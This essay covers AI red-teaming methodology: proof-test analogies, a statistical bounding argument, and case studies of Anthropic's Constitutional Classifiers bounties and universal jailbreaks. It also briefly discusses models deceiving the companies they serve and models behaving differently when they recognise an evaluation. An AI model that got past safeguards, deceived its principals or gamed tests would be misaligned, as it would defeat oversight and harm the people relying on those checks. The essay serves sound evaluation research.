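# Red-teaming AI systems under conditions harsher than deployment

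## What a test harsher than deployment is

In a proof test, engineers load a structure beyond anything they expect it to carry in service, before anyone relies on it. If a crane lifts more than its rated load, or a tank holds more than its working pressure, without failing, the engineers accept it for use. Some safety tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems work the same way. The testers give an attacker more knowledge or time than a real one would have, switch off part of the system's protection, or put the system in a situation that rewards misconduct more than ordinary use does. If they find no failure, they infer that the system should also hold up under milder, everyday conditions.

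That inference requires a clear idea of what makes one test harsher than another, which is hard to define for AI. Structural engineers have had about a century to work on their version of this problem.

### Proof tests and the factor of safety

A strength requirement starts from a forecast. The US airworthiness rules for airliners, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, use the term *limit load* for the largest load that designers expect in service. Multiplying it by a *factor of safety* gives the *ultimate load*, and unless another rule says otherwise the factor is 1.5:

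$$\text{ultimate load} = 1.5 \times \text{limit load}$$

Suppose the designers expect the worst gust or manoeuvre in an aircraft's life to put 100 tonnes on its wings. The wings must carry 100 tonnes without harmful permanent bending, and 150 tonnes for at least three seconds without breaking, though they may be left bent. The manufacturer may use calculations instead of a test only if experience has shown them to be reliable for that kind of structure.

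Nobody derived the 1.5 factor of safety used for aircraft. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen trace it to the US Army's air arm, which used a nominal factor of 2 in the early 1920s, introduced 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then aeroplanes with roughly that margin were flying safely. The margin exists mainly because aircraft sometimes meet greater loads than their designers forecast. In 1979 a Boeing 727 over Michigan rolled into a spiral dive, lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and exceeded its airframe's speed limit, but landed badly damaged with everyone alive. In 1966 a Boeing 707 over Japan met a gust far above its design limit and broke up. The factor also allows for parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. It does not allow for a mistaken analysis, a bad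 design or a missing bolt, and Zipay and his co-authors regard it as luck if the spare strength saves an aircraft from one of those.

Spacecraft engineers use "proof test" a little more narrowly. In NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), a proof test loads the unit that will fly above the limit load but below the point where the metal would deform harmfully. The minimum for metal propellant tanks is only 1.05 times the limit load. To check the design rather than the workmanship of one unit, NASA usually builds a second, identical structure for launch vehicles and crewed craft, because the first must remain fit to fly. It tests the second to ultimate load, which for metal is 1.4 times the limit load. AI testers can push the same model they plan to release as hard as they like, because attacking a copy does not damage the model.

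The load is also not the only thing an engineer can turn up. AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method*, a chapter of a handbook on designing aircraft that tolerate damage, explains what a proof test does about cracks. Every crack has a stress at which it will break the part, and longer cracks need less stress. In the simplest textbook case the critical length is

$$a = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

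where σ is the stress and K the material's toughness, its resistance to cracking. A part that survives a proof test at 1.5 times its service stress can therefore hold no crack longer than 1/1.5², or 44%, of the length that would break it in service. Cracks grow with use, and the remaining 56% is time in hand. Some steels and titanium alloys lose toughness in the cold, so an engineer who chills the part can screen out still smaller cracks at the same load.

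According to the same chapter, an engineer who wants a conservative estimate (one that errs towards overstating the risk) must assume that the tested material was as tough as it could plausibly have been, because tough material could have survived the test with a long crack in it. Assuming weak material could lead the engineer to underestimate the length of the remaining cracks, even though it sounds like the cautious choice.

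### Red teams and what they look for

In AI, the counterpart of the proof load is usually a person trying to make the system misbehave. A *red team* is a group of people or programs whose job is to make a system fail so that its developers learn of its weaknesses before anyone else does. The term comes from war games, in which the red team played the enemy, and reached AI through computer security. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the common form of red-teaming, in which testers know what a model is not supposed to do and keep prompting it, changing their approach as they go, to try to make it do that. Most of the models tested are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own and now also write code and operate other software.

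Practitioners agree on little beyond that. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), compared six published exercises and surveyed the research literature, and found that purpose, method, access and reporting all varied. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, had defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". As they point out, this definition doesn't specify which flaws to look for, who should look for them, or with what resources. For harsher tests, resources are the most important of these three.

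A *threat model* describes who might cause harm, with what knowledge and resources, and by what route. An example is a person without scientific training who uses an ordinary paid account to seek help with a poison. Many exercises have no threat model this specific. Feffer and colleagues found that developers more often asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general, hoping for variety, and that testers short of time sometimes kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce.

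A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a capable model from being used for harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), and ban users who misuse the service. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a model to show the most it can do. CSET notes that people often use "red-teaming" and "elicitation" interchangeably, which causes confusion because getting past a safeguard is a different task from measuring what the model behind it can do.

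A *failure* is the outcome testers are looking for: someone breaks a safeguard, the model completes a dangerous task, or the system behaves harmfully. A *pass* is a test run, or a whole campaign of runs, without a failure. Testers have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. NASA counts excessive deformation of a structure as well as rupture, and AI testers must similarly decide whether to count a model giving half of a forbidden answer, or a wrong one.

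When a developer tests whether a model can plan an attack on a computer network, a score of zero counts as a pass, whereas on a school exam or a public benchmark it would be a failure. A tester who writes poor instructions and gives up early will therefore record passes, even if the model has the ability and a stronger test would have revealed it.

### The definition

A *harsher test* is a test under which the same system is at least as likely to fail as it is in deployment. "Deployment" here covers the users, attackers, tools, safeguards and volume of use that the system meets once its developer has released it. In symbols, for a given system and a given kind of failure,

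$$p_{\text{test}} \ge p_{\text{deployment}}$$

where each *p* is the probability of that failure under the conditions named.

This definition ignores how strenuous the test was, how much it cost and how clever the testers were. It is also weaker than it looks, because a test exactly as harsh as deployment qualifies. Nobody knows either probability beforehand, so anyone who claims that a test is harsher has to argue for it, much as an aircraft designer has to defend a limit load. Under the airworthiness rules, designers must validate the methods they use to determine those loads with measurements in flight, unless the methods have already proved reliable. AI developers can watch how people use their systems, which helps with common uses but much less with the rare, determined attacker who takes care not to stand out.

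The words "a given kind of failure" matter because a change that makes a test harsher for one kind of failure can make it milder for another. NASA's rules on internal pressure account for this. Pressure inside a thin-walled tank tends to burst it, but it also stiffens the walls against buckling, which is why an unopened drinks can is hard to crush. So when engineers check a tank for buckling, NASA requires them to use the *lowest* pressure expected in service, without multiplying it by the factor of safety as they do the other loads. Multiplying the pressure too would make the test harsher for bursting but milder for buckling.

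The two probabilities also need the same unit. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts in ordinary use and once in 1,000 against a strong red team. The red team's test is ten times harsher per attempt. But a campaign of 1,000 attempts has about a 37% chance of producing no failures, while a million attempts by the public would produce around 100. A campaign of that size is therefore much less likely to produce a failure than public use is. Anyone who calls a test harsher should say whether they mean per attempt or overall.

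### Safeguards, capabilities and conduct

What a tester turns up depends on what is under test. For safeguards it is the contest between attacker and defence, and the tester can work on either side of it. The attacker can have more skill or time than the threat model supposes, or an account that nobody bans. The defence can be weaker than the one the public will meet, for instance with one of its classifiers switched off. (CSET suggests including a wholly unguarded version of the model in such exercises, though for another purpose: comparing the two versions shows how much work the guardrails do.)

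Security engineers have long reasoned this way. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers, including that the system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. This became *Kerckhoffs's principle*, which is to assume that the attacker knows the whole design and to let security rest on the key alone. An army can change a key overnight, but a design that thousands of officers use will leak sooner or later and takes years to replace. Cryptographers therefore test a cipher against people who know exactly how it works. This test is harsher than facing an enemy who has to guess the design, so a cipher that survives it should survive that enemy too.

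Kerckhoffs's principle applies less neatly to AI than to ciphers. A cipher has a public design and a small, replaceable secret key, so a tester can reveal everything except the key. Refusal training and classifiers have no such key. A tester who reveals their full design gives the attacker a copy to practise on, and it is then hard to say what secret remains. How much to reveal is therefore a matter of judgement, as it is in Google DeepMind's proposal to give red teams extra advantages. The principle also covers only what the attacker knows, so it gives no guidance on how much time, money or skill the attacker should have.

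To find out whether a model can do a dangerous task at all, testers try to elicit more from it than the most resourceful person who might misuse it could. They write better instructions than that person would, allow more attempts, supply more tools or give the model extra training, and they often remove its refusals too. Feffer and colleagues found that expert testers sometimes worked with versions of models that lacked safety guardrails, whereas members of the public, whom some companies recruited in large numbers, used the ordinary interface under a time limit. Only the expert testing without guardrails can plausibly be called harsher than deployment.

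*Conduct* means what a system does when nobody is attacking it. Developers worry, for example, that a model managing a company's correspondence might deceive the company if that would help it finish an assigned task. To test for this, they build a scenario in which harmful conduct helps the model reach its goal, then increase the benefit of that conduct or remove the permitted ways of reaching the goal. These conditions are usually called "temptation" and "pressure", but the terms don't have to imply anything about what goes on inside the model.

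Conduct fits the engineering picture worst of the three objects of testing. Testers can't measure temptation the way engineers measure load. More load brings a wing closer to breaking, but a more lurid scene may make a model less likely to misbehave if it recognises that the scene is staged. The inequality in the definition can therefore fail even when testers have made every condition they could think of harsher.

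### Three tests that look similar

A *realistic test* copies deployment as closely as it can, in order to estimate what will happen there. CSET recommends moves in this direction, such as releasing a system to a small group of users first, as software companies do with beta versions. Feffer and colleagues list questions that every red team should answer, including whether the testers' resources realistically mirror those of the adversary. A mismatch is a defect in a realistic test, but a harsher test should give the testers greater resources than the adversary has, and the interesting question is whether it does.

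A *test to destruction* looks for the breaking point. Engineers add load until the wing snaps, and the result is a measurement, such as the wing breaking at 1.6 times the limit load or, for an AI safeguard, holding for forty hours of expert work. A harsher test stops at a level the testers chose beforehand and returns a pass or a failure, so it does not locate the breaking point. NASA says that its tests of flight structures above limit load but below yield do not directly verify how much margin is left. AI red teams often drift from one kind of test into the other, particularly when they are paid for each weakness they find. If they carry on until something breaks, how long it took is more informative than the fact that it broke.

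A difficult benchmark is the last kind of test that can be mistaken for a harsher one. A model may fail a set of olympiad geometry problems and still write an excellent fraudulent email, because the difficulty of the problems is unrelated to the risk. In tests for dangerous capabilities, harder tasks make the test *milder* by the definition above, because completing the task counts as the failure and a harder task makes that less likely. Suppose a real criminal needs help with something that any competent technician could do, but the tester sets a problem that would stretch a specialist. If the model scores zero, the developer has learned very little about whether it could help the criminal. To make the test harsher, the tester should keep the task that the threat model describes and give the model more help with it.

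### A hard case

Suppose a red team has unlimited time to test an assistant that will be able to search the web and read its user's email once released. The testers can only use the language model in a chat window, without the search engine or the mailbox. They have far more time than any real attacker but less access than any ordinary user, so it is unclear whether the test is harsher than deployment overall.

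Whether a test is harsher than deployment depends on the route to failure. If a test gives attackers more time than they would have in deployment, it is probably harsher for attempts to talk the model into writing forbidden text, because more time should make success more likely. But if nothing in the test fetches web pages, extra time can't show whether the assistant would carry out instructions hidden in one. CSET makes the general point that testing a language model by itself will not reveal weaknesses that arise between the model and the outside services its application exchanges data with.

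Adding the routes together hides which failures the test misses. Suppose that over some fixed period the forbidden-text failure has a 1% chance of happening in deployment and a 5% chance in the test, while the web-page failure has a 3% chance in deployment and no chance in the test. The total is about 4% in deployment and 5% in the test, so the test counts as harsher overall even though it cannot reveal the failure more likely to happen in deployment. If the web-page failure had a 10% chance in deployment, the same test would count as milder overall, although the testers had done nothing differently.

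Testers could make up some of the difference by pasting the text of a hostile web page into the chat by hand and seeing what the model does with it. This is closer to the real situation but still leaves out whatever the search engine, the mailbox and the software between them would add. Giving the red team the search and email tools is better. Where that is impossible, the developer can still claim that the test is harsher than deployment for forbidden text in conversation, but has to make a separate case about web pages and email.

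## Why passing a harder test can limit the risk in ordinary use

Suppose a developer has shown that a test is harsher than deployment for one kind of failure, such as getting a model to write forbidden text in conversation, and the red team then finds no failures. The developer would like to conclude that this failure is rare in ordinary use too. The inference is called the *bounding argument*, because it treats the failure rate in the harsher test as an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. It has four premises:

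1. The system is at least as likely to fail in the test as in deployment.
2. The testers have measured the failure rate in the test and can state an upper limit on it.
3. The system they tested had no stronger defences than the one the developer releases.
4. The system did not behave better because someone was testing it.

If all four hold, the upper limit from the test also holds in deployment. With *U* for that limit,

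$$p_{\text{deployment}} \le p_{\text{test}} \le U$$

Premises 1 and 2 supply the two inequalities, and the others ensure that both probabilities describe the same system. Crane inspectors can assume this because the crane they test is the one that will be used, and it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. AI developers often test one version and release another. A language model may also recognise a test and act differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of the model's own conduct, and less in tests of whether outsiders can get past a filter.

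A harsher test is attractive because it does not have to reproduce deployment. It only needs attackers who are at least as likely to succeed as the real ones. A realistic test of misuse would need a fair sample of real attacks, and in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reports knowing of no large public collection of them.

### The limit that a clean record supports

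Zero failures in a test doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the upper limit, the testers ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became too surprising to believe. By convention that point is a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

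If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. A system that failed more often than that would pass all 300 trials less than one time in twenty. The chance that the true rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it depends on what the testers believed before they started.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Kaur credits this shortcut to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who wrote about it in 1983. Lower limits require many more trials, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

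Independence is the harder condition to meet. Testers often write families of prompts by rewording one idea many times, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ measures how strongly the results within it agree. With families of ten and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 prompts then count as about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%.

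The correction is larger for human attackers. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the prompts aren't independent. One campaign without a success gives an upper limit of 95% on the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, and five such campaigns by separate experts give 45%. These limits aren't comparable with a limit per prompt. Still, a developer who reports thousands of hours of expert attack may have only a few dozen statistically independent trials.

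### Harsher in one respect and milder in another

One objection to premise 1 is that it assumes a single scale of harshness, when attackers differ in skill, time, tools, feedback and choice of target. The chat-only red team with unlimited time had this problem. Kaur gives a general mathematical version, in which a clean result on one distribution of inputs places no limit on the failure rate under another unless something links the two. For example, if a filter never works on requests in Welsh, testers who write only in English can be far cleverer than any real user and still find nothing, while anyone who makes a harmful request in Welsh gets past the filter.

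Kaur also measured how much some common tests differ from ordinary use. Within two public collections of harmful prompts, the prompts were a little over three times as similar to one another as they were to a sample of 9,089 real user requests. As Kaur says, this shows only that the collections don't resemble ordinary conversation. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended.

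*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that work, as an estimate of a quantity that the threat model defines. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue, and under what conditions they work. Comparing rates from different threat models can be like comparing three-year survival under an old medical treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The paper covers comparisons between systems and between methods of attack, but a developer who compares a test with deployment faces the same difficulty.

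The bounding argument can still hold despite this, because it requires only an ordering, not a precise comparison. The developer should keep the definition of success and the range of goals fixed, and change only the conditions, always in the attacker's favour. If the test is at least as favourable to the attacker in every respect, and no advantage interferes with another, premise 1 is reasonable. Few real tests are likely to fully meet that condition, so most honest claims of this kind will exclude some routes, such as the Welsh requests.

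### Fifty testers and a million users

Premise 1 can hold per attempt or per person without holding overall. Suppose that 50 testers each have a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, so the developer will probably record a pass. After release, a million users each have a 0.001% chance of breaking it, which makes the test a thousand times harsher per person than deployment. But the expected number of breaks in deployment is still ten, and at least one is almost certain.

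The developer could run more trials. With 299 testers of the same ability, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one break, and with 1,000 testers the expected number of breaks would be ten, the same as among the public. Few developers can recruit that many experts, which is one reason to automate attacks.

The other reply is to state the limit per person and multiply it by the number of people. If fifty testers all fail to break the safeguard, the 95% upper limit on each person's chance of breaking it is 5.8%. Multiplied by a million users, that allows up to 58,000 breaks, a limit that is valid but too high to be useful. The developer needs further evidence to lower it. If only 1,000 of the million users will ever try to break the safeguard, and they are no more capable than the testers, the limit falls to 58. Evidence that testers are a thousand times as likely to succeed as the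 average user (an acceleration factor of 1,000) would also lower it to 58. Both limits are above the ten breaks that actually occur.

Multiplying the rate per person by the number of users works for harms that add up one by one. It works much less well for a published bypass, because one person can find it and thousands can copy it. The risk then depends on the chance that anyone finds a bypass, which can still be high among a million users when the rate per person is low.

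### A bounty on a system too strict to release

The best-documented test of premise 3, that the tested system is no better defended than the released one, comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a safeguard against *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get past its protections. They start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and have a language model generate training examples from it. They use these examples to train two classifiers. One screens what the user sends, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

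The target was the *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need correct help at many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional harmful answer would be much less useful than a method that works reliably.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000 and estimates that 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and surveys that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded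 on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of the model without safeguards, no report succeeded on more than five.

The bounty was harsher than real use in several ways. Anthropic described the system's architecture to the participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try again. Sharma and colleagues call this conservative because an ordinary user would struggle to judge the answers. The bounty was milder in other ways. Answers earned payment once they contained half the full detail, so attackers had little reason to look for something stronger, and everyone worked on the same preset questions in a chat window.

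The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A classifier scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. A system that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test. No company could sell a chatbot that turned away nearly half its customers' requests, so the bounty tested a stricter system than Anthropic could release. Premise 3 therefore fails, and the clean result places no limit on the failure rate of a releasable version.

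Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and built an improved version. It covered the same subjects as the prototype and refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. A version limited to chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and in automated tests it cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The improved classifiers also did better than the prototype on a replayed sample of prompts from the bounty. But Sharma and colleagues warn that the replay results may not be representative, because participants wrote those prompts to attack the prototype. An *adaptive attacker*, who studies a particular defence and changes the attack to suit it, would have looked for the new version's own weaknesses.

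Premise 3 has to cover the software around the classifiers as well as the classifiers themselves. In the bounty, a report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a fault in that software. The fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had raised a flag. The researchers didn't count it against the classifiers. That is fair when judging only the classifiers, but a user who met the same fault in a released product would still have received the text.

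The software developer Simon Willison objected on his weblog in February 2025 that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. The results partly support him, since more than 30 reports contained a half-detailed answer to the easiest question. Sharma and colleagues reply with a simple model of a weapon project as a chain of steps. Their best attacker got full detail on six questions out of ten. If a project had ten independent steps and needed full detail at each, a 60% chance of success per step would give a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of completing the whole chain. Real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult, and an attacker could look up some of the missing ones elsewhere. I think the distinction between partial and universal jailbreaks is sound, but passing the test is evidence only against universal ones.

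### The public demonstration

Anthropic then opened a guarded version of Claude for anyone to attack from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over about 3,700 hours. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but in the last two days four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another had used a borderline one.

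Anthropic names two ways in which the demonstration was easier for attackers than real use. Attackers learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real service it could investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses as they appeared.

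The two results alone don't establish that the strict prototype was harder to break than the demonstration system, let alone unbreakable, though there are good reasons to expect a stricter filter to be harder to break. If each of the 183 bounty participants had had the same 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak as each person in the demonstration, the probability that all of them would have failed is 0.58. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the probability that the bounty would have produced none is about 0.28. These estimates are rough because the questions, the feedback and the people all differed.

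### What the successors have shown

Later tests came closer to meeting premise 3. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bounty on several systems, all with refusal rates low enough for a commercial service. Like the 2025 prototype, the "last-generation" system used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, but it refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. Red teamers found four universal jailbreaks in it, after an average of 27 hours of work. The prototype's clean record did not carry over to a releasable system with the same basic design.

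The newer systems use an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request that prompted it. To save money, the later ones screen every exchange with a cheap first stage and send only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Red-team effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty prototype | about 44% | about 4,720 hours | 0 |
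| Public demonstration | not published | about 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Last-generation system | 0.073% | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 569,000 queries | 0 in the bounty, some by outside experts |
| Production-grade system | 0.050% | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 0 |

The production-grade system bears most directly on the bounding argument. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for it. Anthropic also measured its refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the red team had attacked a system that Anthropic could actually release.

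The clean record is limited evidence of improvement, because this system faced far fewer queries than the last-generation one. At the last-generation rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 on average, and none about 32% of the time. The count of lesser breaks, those that answered more than five of the eight questions, is more informative. At the older rate, 3.7 would be expected. The red team found one, and a result that low would occur by chance about 12% of the time. These results suggest a real improvement but aren't conclusive, and they are weaker evidence than the percentages imply, because queries from the same attacker aren't independent.

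The two-stage system shows why premise 1 may not hold. Participants in its bounty found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The participants were therefore not the strongest attackers available. In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers after human red teams had largely failed.

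Its researchers have broken every leading model they have tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time this takes rose for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. If enough work can break any safeguard, a failure rate means little unless the developer also reports how much work the attackers put in.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, expresses the limit as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For its July 2026 announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards*, it ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, combining public techniques. It could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,200. But if the average cost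 were $14,200, a search with that budget would still fail 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result supports only an average cost above about $4,700, and only for attackers who rely on published techniques.

### When the public counts failures differently

In the case of Claude Fable 5, testers and outsiders also disagreed about what counted as a failure. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, two governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak. Unlike the 2025 prototype, these safeguards were released, although many users complained that they blocked too much.

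Days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and the company shut it off for everyone. As Anthropic understood it, the reason was a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a narrow bypass was not a reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

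As far as the statement shows, the bypass didn't contradict the test result. The testers had found no universal jailbreaks, and there were no reports yet of the public finding one. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow bypasses were possible, so the result put no limit on them. The government seems to have considered a narrow bypass serious enough to act on, so the test's definition of failure was the wrong one for the government's purposes.

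Even when a definition is agreed, someone has to apply it to each case. In June 2026, Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported that a researcher had publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the text hadn't come from the model and that the rest was general information already in public sources. The bounty's graders had a written rubric and an unguarded model's answers for comparison. To count failures in deployment on the same basis, someone, preferably outside the company that sells the model, would have to apply that rubric to claims like this one.

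## What a pass and a failure each prove

An upper limit on a failure rate depends on how many trials the testers ran and how many failures they saw. It doesn't measure how often an acceptable system would fail the same test. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that too, because safe systems will also fail a harsh enough test.

Here, a system is *unsafe* if it would fail in deployment more often than the developer will accept, and *safe* otherwise. An unsafe system fails the test with probability *q*₁, and a safe one with probability *q*₀. The developer starts with some odds that the system is unsafe and updates them after the test using Bayes' rule, which multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, often called the Bayes factor. This ratio is the probability of the test result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe.

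An unsafe system passes one test with probability 1 − *q*₁ and passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*₁)ⁿ. The same holds for a safe system with *q*₀ in place of *q*₁, so the ratio for *n* passes is

$$\frac{P(n\text{ passes}\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(n\text{ passes}\mid\text{safe})}=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

and the ratio for one failure in a single test is

$$\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{safe})}=\frac{q_1}{q_0}$$

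A result with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely that the system is unsafe, and a result with a ratio above 1 makes it more likely. The same change in a test can affect the two ratios very differently. If testers raise *q*₁ from 0.9 to 0.999, unsafe systems fail only 11% more often but pass one-hundredth as often.

### Four tests of one system

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its system is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 4. The developer runs a test that 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones fail. An unsafe system is one ninth as likely to pass as a safe one (0.1/0.9), so a pass lowers the odds that the system is unsafe to 1 to 36, a probability of 2.7%. An unsafe system is nine times as likely to fail as a safe one, so a failure raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

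The table gives the same calculation for this test and three others. The "chance of a pass" is the developer's estimate before running the test. It takes into account that the system could be either safe or unsafe.

| Test | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Chance of a pass | Probability unsafe after a pass | Probability unsafe after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.01 | 97% | 18.5% | 71% |
| Discriminating | 0.90 | 0.10 | 74% | 2.7% | 69% |
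| Very harsh | 0.999 | 0.85 | 12% | 0.17% | 23% |
| Harsh but undiscriminating | 0.90 | 0.85 | 14% | 14% | 21% |

Making a test harsher can make a pass stronger evidence that a system is safe and a failure weaker evidence that it is unsafe. Passing the mild test barely changes the developer's estimate, because most unsafe systems would pass too, but failing it is alarming because safe systems almost never fail it. Passing the very harsh test makes it almost certain that the system is safe, while failing it raises the probability that the system is unsafe only from 20% to 23%.

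Some trade of this kind is unavoidable because, in each row, the two final probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the 20% the developer started with. The developer expects to see a failure in the very harsh test 88% of the time, so a failure there can't raise the probability by much.

The harsh but undiscriminating test catches as many unsafe systems as the discriminating one, but it also fails 85% of safe systems, so both a pass and a failure are weak evidence. Harshness helps only if safe systems still sometimes pass. If testers made the conditions so extreme that every system failed, a failure would not help them tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

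### Why the success rate of an attack is not enough

*Discrimination* is how far a test's failure rate differs between unsafe and safe systems. Kaur measures the discrimination of a pass in bits, where one bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe:

$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

Passing one campaign that fails 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides 3.17 bits of evidence that a model is safe. Passing every prompt in a fixed benchmark of 520 provides only 0.38 bits if an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000. For the developer who started with a 20% probability that the model is unsafe, passing the benchmark lowers that probability to about 16%, while passing the campaign lowers it to 2.7%. The benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as the campaign.

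Kaur's rates are illustrative and don't describe any published test, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which on models known to be unsafe estimates only *q*₁. Five passes against a red team with rates of 0.9 and 0.85 provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one pass against the red team with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, even though both teams have a 90% success rate against unsafe models. If *q*₀ were also 0.9, a pass would provide no evidence.

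Kaur's measure counts how much evidence a pass would provide, not how likely a pass is. The very harsh test scores highest of the four, at 7.2 bits, but the system will probably not pass it. Averaged over a pass and a failure, the discriminating test removes about half of the developer's uncertainty, and none of the other three removes more than 6%. A developer that can run only one test would usually do better with the discriminating one, unless it needs a probability as low as a pass on the very harsh test can give.

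The formula for one failure also needs care when the testers run many trials. If they see one failure in *n* trials, the other *n* − 1 were passes, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{q_1}{q_0}\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n-1}$$

Kaur compares one failure with no failures on the same 520 prompts, still assuming that an unsafe model fails twice as often as a safe one. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 10,000, a single failure gives 0.96 bits of evidence that the model is unsafe, while no failures gives only 0.04 bits that it is safe. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 100, both results are evidence of safety, with 3.8 bits from no failures and 2.8 from a single failure, because an unsafe model should have failed about five times. Rejecting a model after one failure therefore makes sense when failures are rare and serious, but is a mistake when they are common.

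### Severe tests in Popper and Mayo

Philosophers of science have similarly asked when surviving a test counts in a theory's favour. Popper (1957), in *Science*, a lecture on the difference between science and pseudo-science, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain anything, including both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save one. If a theory fits every possible observation, no observation supports it, just as a pass is no evidence of safety when unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones.

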